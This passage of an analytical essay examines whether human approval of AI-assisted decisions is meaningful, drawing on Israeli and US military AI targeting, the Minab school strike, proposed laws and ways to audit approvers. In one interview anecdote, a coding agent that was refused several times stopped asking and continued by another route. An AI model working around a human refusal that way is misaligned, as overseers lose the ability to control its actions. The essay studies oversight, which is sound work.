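The Israeli military replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, The Conversation reports. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. The military described what analysts have to do, while B. described what happened in practice, and people don't always follow instructions. +972 Magazine's findings rest on the accounts of six intelligence officers, according to its article *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. The 20-second figure is an estimate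 from memory, and a log of approvals would be much better evidence.

If B.'s account is right, the number of targets doesn't fully explain the short checks. Fifty targets at 20 seconds each take less than 17 minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, an officer with no other duties could have spent more than nine minutes on each. The army seems to have accepted a minimal check, and B. said that it "saved a lot of time". More time wouldn't have improved that check much, because confirming that someone is a man does little to show whether he is a fighter.

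### The pace of American strikes on Iran

The United States used AI on a large scale in its war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026. It made 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI did work in seconds that used to take hours or days, but that a human always made the final decision.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that AI had contributed to an attack on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The work was done through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for finding and processing targets. According to a think tank's count reported by Al-Monitor (2026), the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

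These figures don't show how long anyone spent on an approval. With 2,000 targets in 96 hours, one officer working around the clock would have had an average of 2.9 minutes for each, but 20 officers dividing the targets among them would have had nearly an hour. Planners may also have examined some targets long before the war. Several people also handle each target. Defense One (2026) lists stages at which a specialist matches targets to weapons and a lawyer advises the commander. These stages add checks, but each person may assume that someone else has confirmed what the target is.

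One strike on the first day hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths. Three sources told CNN that commanders had bypassed repeated warnings that their intelligence was out of date, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were in the software that planners used to develop targets. Egypt Independent, which carried CNN's reporting, says two sources attributed the decision to "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

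If the sources are right, this was closer to a deadline problem than to the gradual loss of attention that some programmers described, though commanders also had a large number of targets to approve. Unlike approvers in the experiments where they couldn't see what was wrong, the commanders had the warning available and went ahead anyway, so a better screen might not have helped.

AI's part in the strike is unresolved. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

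### What the rules require

Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the policy without a vote in Congress.

Several bills would put stronger requirements into law. One would require human oversight or approval whenever the military intentionally uses an AI-enabled weapon to kill, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. That could catch some of the AI's mistakes, but only if the other source were up to date, which the intelligence on Minab reportedly wasn't. The bill exempts missile defence. The exemption is practical, since an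 incoming missile leaves little time to consult anyone, but the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft were also operating a missile defence system.

A requirement for human approval doesn't ensure a good check. If Petraeus is right about Minab, the strike there would have met such a requirement. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Just Security reviewed a group of Senate bills and found that they didn't specify how much time, information and independence an approver needs. ARI and its allies asked Congress to require enough time and information for "genuine judgment", but that phrase would also need a definition.

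A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin comes closer to a measurable standard. It would require the Pentagon to show that an AI system for using force makes no more errors than trained human operators, so the Pentagon would first have to know how often those operators are wrong.

### Records that would show how good approvals are

Even basic facts about approvals can be hard to obtain. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress didn't have enough detail to know whether a person always approves strikes. Four kinds of record would make it possible to judge the quality of approvals in both software and military targeting.

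Software can log how long a request was open on the approver's screen and which supporting documents the approver opened. A very short time can show that the approver didn't read the request, though a request can also stay open for a long time without being read.

Records of refusals should include the reason and what happened next. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Someone should also re-examine a sample of refused proposals. Otherwise, the organisation can't tell good refusals from wrongful ones.

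**Inserting known bad proposals as tests** measures wrongful approvals directly, as Anthropic's planted command did. Random audits of real approvals are much less efficient when bad proposals are rare. If an auditor checks 300 approvals and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad ones could still be as high as 1%, which would be 440 wrongful approvals a year for someone who approves 44,000 requests. An approver who catches 80 of 100 planted proposals probably catches between 71% and 87% of proposals like them. The tests have to be harmless if approved. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so the dangerous command never ran. A military could do the same in rehearsals with no connection to real weapons.

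Yu and colleagues suggest showing code reviewers their approval rates alongside the faults that later appear in the code, which would also give them some of the feedback they need to improve. In war, the facts are much harder to establish. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American attack in Syria in 2019, in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and a commander called in a strike that killed two men. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, then opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Without an agreed account of who was in the vehicle, nobody can judge whether the approval was right.
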